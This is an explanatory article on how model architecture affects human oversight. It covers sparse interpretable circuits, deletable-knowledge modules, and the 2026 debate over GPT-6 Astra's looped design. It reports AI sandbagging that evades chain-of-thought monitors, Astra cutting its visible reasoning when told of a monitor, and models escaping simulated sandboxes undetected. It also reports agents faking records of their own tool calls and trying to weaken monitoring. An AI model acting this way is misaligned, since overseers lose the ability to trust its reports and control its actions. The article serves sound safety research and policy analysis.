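Another approach is to train a model whose computation people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set nearly all the weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. A mixture of experts is sparse in a different way, since the weights inside its experts are mostly nonzero.

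The researchers trained these models on Python code and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. When sparse and ordinary models predicted equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. A model kept its performance on a task when everything outside that task's circuit was removed, but did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

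One circuit determines whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. By reading the circuit, they found a failure caused by attention's averaging before anyone had seen it, which is what overseers would want from such a method. Attackers could use the method too, since the researchers used the same circuit to construct misleading inputs.

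*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models. But many concepts in the sparse models were spread over several nodes, especially in more complex tasks.

The main obstacle to using sparse models is the computation they need, which is 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary model of the same ability, in both training and use. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to train or fully interpret frontier models this way.

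Researchers have suggested using a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. In a preliminary test, they trained linear maps between the two models' internal vectors. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A sparse model trained only on cases of deception or refusal might be affordable, but nobody knows whether such behavior has a circuit as simple as the one for quotation marks.

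### Knowledge in removable parameters

Developers can filter dangerous text out of the training data so that a model never learns what it contains, but filters miss some of it, and a model for vetted virologists that kept this knowledge would need a separate training run. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling which weights each piece of training text can change, so that chosen knowledge is confined to a known part of the network and developers can delete it later.

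Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserved some attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the knowledge they wanted to remove, then applied a different rule to each kind of text:

- Text labeled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labeled as something else runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
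- Text without a clear label can change all the weights.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. During training, even unlabeled biology text tends to change mostly the reserved weights, because they already handle biology. This makes the method less sensitive to labeling errors than data filtering.

The experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. The method made the model learn general knowledge 6% less efficiently. Restoring the removed biology knowledge took training on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as with strict data filtering. It took 13 million tokens with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal vectors.

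Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own module. A layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main feed-forward network, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are small modules. The operator sets each mᵢ to 1 or 0. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual sources, such as single Wikipedia articles.

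In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data, and removing a subject had a stronger effect in larger models. GRAM added at most 10% to the active feed-forward parameters. When the researchers labeled only half of the training data, a GRAM model with 800 million parameters predicted text on removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A filtered model predicted it as well as an ordinary model does after 85%.

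The 60% figure may understate the removal, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science. Text prediction is therefore an imperfect measure of danger. The recovery tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to restore some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

These methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Its method, REX, copies eight experts in each layer and trains the copies on the hazardous subject, while the original experts train on general text without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU lightly to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

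The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX with the added experts | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| REX without them | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX without them, after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone, after the same fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

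The added experts carry much of the knowledge in Qwen3.5, because restoring them alone raises its score by 48.4 points. They matter less in Intern-S2, where deleting them before the cleanup lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so conventional unlearning removed most of the knowledge from that model.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX with the added experts attached, so that those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge, and deleted them afterward. This is a good test of a developer's own post-training, but it doesn't test fine-tuning by an outsider, because the public model no longer has those experts.

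The full REX procedure also reduces general ability more than deleting the experts alone does. Deletion lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 2.9 points, while the full procedure lowered it by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Much of the loss was in biology and health, where useful knowledge is hard to separate from dangerous knowledge.

For all these methods, the safest public version is one with the part containing the dangerous knowledge deleted. Someone who steals the complete model gets that knowledge too, and on a hosted service, anyone who can change the access settings could turn it back on. The developer also decides which users to trust, and could use the same method to withhold lawful knowledge for commercial or political reasons.

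### Built-in controls at frontier scale

None of these built-in controls has been shown to work in a frontier model. The largest test used REX on a model with 35 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 80 times as many. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Probes and steering vectors are easier to try on very large models because they don't require a new architecture or another pretraining run.

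GRAM's results improved with model size up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also haven't tested how GRAM interacts with post-training, which could spread virology knowledge back into the shared weights. Deleting the module would then leave some of that knowledge behind.

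## How developers weigh architecture against oversight

GRAM's modules have to be part of a model's design before pretraining starts, and the same is true of most architectural choices that affect oversight. The number of layers, the width of the residual stream and whether the model has a loop determine which weights exist and what they learn to do. Changing any of these afterward usually requires repeating much of the training. Safety training, system prompts and monitors come later, and developers can revise them even after release.

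Developers can adjust some designs after training. Shilov and colleagues added their attention gates to finished models, and an operator can run a looped model with fewer loops. Using fewer loops can make the model much less capable, though. Ouro, for example, scored very low with one loop.

Developers also choose an architecture before they know much about how it affects oversight. They can measure cost, speed and perplexity in small trial runs, but they learn much less about monitorability, because a base model doesn't reason at length or follow instructions reliably. By the time they have a post-trained model to test, they have already paid for the large training run.

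Cost is a strong motive for using looped Transformers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which they matched ordinary Transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Prairie and colleagues found much smaller savings when they held training compute fixed, so it's doubtful that a frontier developer would save as much. Another attraction, according to Kahn, is that competitors can't easily copy reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

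Companies keep most of these decisions secret, so the public may first hear of one through the press.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, also called looping. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared the design to Huginn and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

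Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Some of the critics' alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Looped models such as Ouro still write a chain of thought, and the loops add hidden computation before each token. Kahn, for example, mistakenly describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language.

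Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

The reply rules out far deeper designs, such as continuous latent reasoning, but is less informative about smaller changes. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot use the ratio to estimate Astra's depth. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be more useful. If both Sol and Astra are within a factor of two of GPT-4, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol.

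Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra with much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether Astra's hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend. He also asked whether the new design made it natural to add far more depth in the next training run.

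The answer to the first question probably depends on whether OpenAI varied the number of loops in training, since doing so kept some published models from getting worse with extra loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It also says looping could make a later increase easier, because extra layers slow down all of pretraining, whereas a developer could train mostly with few loops and raise the number at the end.

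### What the system card shows

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied the first two rows of this table, and OpenAI supplied the rest.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Reasoning that followed an instruction about the reasoning itself | 48% | 93% |
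| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate errors that a CoT monitor caught when the prompt told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

AISI defined a model's time horizon as the length of problem that the model solves half the time. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high, because the training data could have contained some of the problems.

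In the second row, a model that writes less can seem to have more control. The third row helps with this problem because OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, and Astra was also far ahead of Sol there.

The last row comes from a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the prompt also told them to evade detection, Astra mostly succeeded, but Sol didn't. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. This is a serious problem because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly from its scores on such tests.

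Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, since it rarely did so on its own. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When Astra learned that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less reasoning, and for some successful attacks it wrote none, though nobody had told it to hide anything in that condition. A monitor that also saw its actions still caught every attack.

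OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write out. The model had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming task and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with full access always detected it. This supports the architectural argument for monitoring, because the model could not do long serial work without leaving visible text.

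The test doesn't cover every kind of concealment, however. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task, but a saboteur's notes might look like ordinary work. For example, an agent trying to disable a backup could openly list the servers that hold backups and leave only the decision to disable one unwritten.

OpenAI's production monitor was also less reliable than the specialized monitors. It ranks incidents by urgency, and in some sabotage tests it did not rank Astra's actions as urgent enough to page the security team.

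Other kinds of control improved. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attempts in OpenAI's automated test of prompt injection through outside content, compared with 96.23% for Sol, about an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. The two trends are hard to separate, because a model that reveals less may also receive fewer flags.

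### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to models' growing general capability. Pachocki wrote in the September reply that monitorability was falling "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) names several causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

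Architectural changes may also have contributed to Astra's gain. In OpenAI's November lifecycle study, Pachocki and coauthors found that some such changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but they don't state in their summary how much of Astra's gain came from them.

Astra beat earlier expectations. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups, where extra depth should help.

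This is weaker evidence for looping than it seems. The forecast's data ended soon after February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. A model without loops might beat the old trend by being much better at predicting text.

On the other hand, even a modest increase in depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open-weight models that the no-CoT horizon doubles when the number of layers rises by a factor of 1.3. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by

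2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

AISI measured an 8.6-fold increase in horizon between Sol and Astra. Depth could account for much of the gain if Astra were twice as deep as Sol and loops were as useful as separate layers. Both conditions are uncertain. The open-weight models differed in more than depth, and according to the post, loops would probably help less than new layers. The post also cites a rough calculation by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage benchmark, so danger may not increase as much as the horizon does.

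Looping is a less likely explanation for Astra's control over its reasoning text. Extra depth might help a model solve a problem while writing about something else, but the model must also learn to follow instructions about its reasoning, probably through training. Models may also have learned about monitoring from their training data, since the web now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought.

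OpenAI could test this by training a smaller looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity, giving them the same post-training, and comparing both measures. Outsiders can't do the equivalent for Astra. In the system card, OpenAI describes the model's data and reinforcement learning but not its architecture, so the number of looped layers, the number of loops in training and in use, and the benefit of adding more remain undisclosed. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to share more details.

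### The UK institute's December findings

On December 2, 2026, AISI published a broader assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It explains that monitoring matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and it cites recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't measure how often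 models do it unprompted.

Another experiment tested monitors that see actions but not reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

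The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to rely on monitoring actions if the chain of thought becomes uninformative. Hidden reasoning can't directly explain the difference in detection rates, because the monitor didn't read any model's reasoning.

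Models also seem increasingly aware of evaluations. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models behave better when they suspect a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

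### Company policies and legal duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitoring in January 2026, before the Astra dispute. It recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight. It also advises developers to publish monitorability tests and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that slightly improves capability but makes the reasoning much less legible.

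OpenAI has followed part of this advice. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and code for scoring them.

The Forum's advice on architecture is much weaker than a commitment. It applies when all else is equal, which is rare, because developers consider looping for its better performance or lower cost. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. It sets no limit on depth and no procedure for checking whether a member has weighed the loss of oversight. OpenAI could argue that a small, limited loop is consistent with the brief, and outsiders could not settle the matter.

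Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) tries to fill these gaps. It appeared a week after Astra's release and has three parts:

- Companies would regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of their models, and an independent evaluator would verify the figures.
- They would share evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and outside experts would review it and run experiments of their own.
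- They would publish a policy that defines worrying architectures, the evidence needed to show that one is safe to use, and how the company trades performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Covering internal models matters because a company can abandon a design more easily while it is still a prototype. Evaluators might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving whistleblowers a way to contact the evaluator could be enough.

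If one agent passes part of its KV cache to another, the two can communicate in vectors that people can't read. This may hardly increase the total depth, so depth alone might not reveal it. Redwood Research therefore also wants companies to disclose whether agents communicate or store memories in hidden vectors. Companies could also report whether a new method improves no-CoT capability much more than overall capability.

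The proposal is demanding for companies that treat architecture as a trade secret, and its depth figures would be only rough upper bounds. But stating a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth reveals little about its design. Such a figure would also have been a better answer to the main question about Astra than a comparison with GPT-4, whose depth is secret.

Other developers' public positions are less specific. Google DeepMind researchers developed opaque serial depth, and the company has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity", but their signatures don't bind their employers. As founding members of the Forum, Anthropic and Google also share responsibility for its advice, although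 that advice lets each company decide when performance matters more.

Chinese developers disclose more about some designs because they release the weights. Anyone can count the layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is how Redwood Research calculated its depth. Outsiders can therefore detect a move toward hidden reasoning once a model is released. But releasing weights doesn't commit a developer to avoiding that move, and it reveals nothing about the models a company doesn't release.

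Legal duties mostly concern documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the architecture and number of parameters, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. A voluntary code of practice adds safety reports on the most capable models. These rules don't cap serial depth or require a minimum level of monitorability. In the United Kingdom, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not try to mandate requirements. The institute wants to develop best practice with companies, and this work could later inform formal standards.

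### Readable reasoning or other monitors?

One response to the decline is to design models so that their reasoning stays readable. This is attractive because architecture constrains a model regardless of what it learned in training. Readable reasoning also helps people investigate failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinize it.

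The main difficulty is deciding how much hidden depth is too much. Specialists in circuit complexity have told Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that only a very low limit on depth would help much, and an ordinary Transformer may already exceed it. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents faked records of their own tool calls, also suggests that evading oversight may take less hidden reasoning than researchers once assumed. A model that could work out such a trick silently might then use the faked calls to do further reasoning out of view. If OpenAI is right about the causes, a company could give up looping and still lose much of its ability to monitor its models.

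Another response is to accept some loss of chain-of-thought monitoring and invest in other monitors. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI plans to combine it with monitors with direct access to the network's internal activity. If one monitor missed 20% of incidents and another missed 30%, and their errors were independent, only 6% of incidents would get past both. In practice, their errors may coincide, for instance if both have trouble with the same unfamiliar kind of attack.

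A monitor with access to a model's internal activity could translate it into text. Researchers commonly build such a translator by inserting a vector from the monitored model into a second model's input, in place of a token's embedding, and training the second model to describe or answer questions about the text that produced the vector. They know that text during training, so they can correct wrong answers. Afterward, an overseer can question the second model about the first model's internal activity at a point where the first has written nothing.

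Like the decoders proposed for looped models, a translator could make errors that are hard to detect. It is a language model, so it can produce a plausible description even when the vector contains little relevant information. Developers would also have to retrain or retest it whenever the monitored model changed. But a translator doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it could catch some of what a chain-of-thought monitor misses.

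Outside evaluators usually can't use such tools because they lack access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, argues that evaluators need this access to counter models' awareness of being tested. Evaluators have trouble even with written reasoning. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought from users partly because publishing it would create pressure to clean it up. Withholding it may keep the text informative, but outsiders must then rely on the company's own monitoring.

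A more pessimistic view is that the chain of thought is already too fragile for a safety argument to depend on it. Astra's sandbagging results support this for tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also wrote less when it merely had information about a monitor, which supports this view too. On this view, developers should rely more on slower development, containment, and software that blocks dangerous actions. These measures also work when a model's reasoning is unreadable, though AISI's sandbox results show that containment must be much stronger than it was in the weakest test.

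An incriminating chain of thought is still good evidence of a problem, although the pessimists are probably right that an empty or harmless-looking one is no longer good evidence of safety. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken internal monitoring, but these attempts were visible in their reasoning. METR, an independent evaluation group, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with the reasoning. Giving up that information would make sense only if keeping it had very large drawbacks.

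### Competition and restraint

How much a developer gives up by rejecting a less monitorable architecture depends partly on what competitors do. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives the example of a looped model that performs as well as an ordinary one with 1.38 times as many parameters. At that ratio, a company could match an ordinary 10-trillion-parameter model with a looped model of 7.25 trillion. A competitor that rejected the loop would have to store 38% more parameters or accept a weaker model, while the harm from less monitorable AI would fall largely on other people.

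Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can't tell whether its rivals are using more hidden computation may assume that they are and do the same. This is why Pachocki worried that false reports alone could start a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Many of the people in this argument already agreed that the problem was important. Both sides had written the 2025 position paper together (TNW, 2026).

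Companies have their own reasons to keep models readable. OpenAI uses the chain of thought to study how training has changed its models, and a developer that can't investigate an incident may have to stop using the model that caused it. The technical incentives to make models less readable are also fairly weak for now. Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because further loops were a poor use of compute, so companies could agree to a limit at that level without giving up much. If someone finds an efficient way to use hundreds of loops, companies would have to give up far more to keep the same agreement.

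Pachocki doesn't expect technical work by individual companies to be enough. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. For hidden reasoning, such a standard would need verified reports like those Redwood Research proposes, because rivals can't detect a looped architecture from outside.
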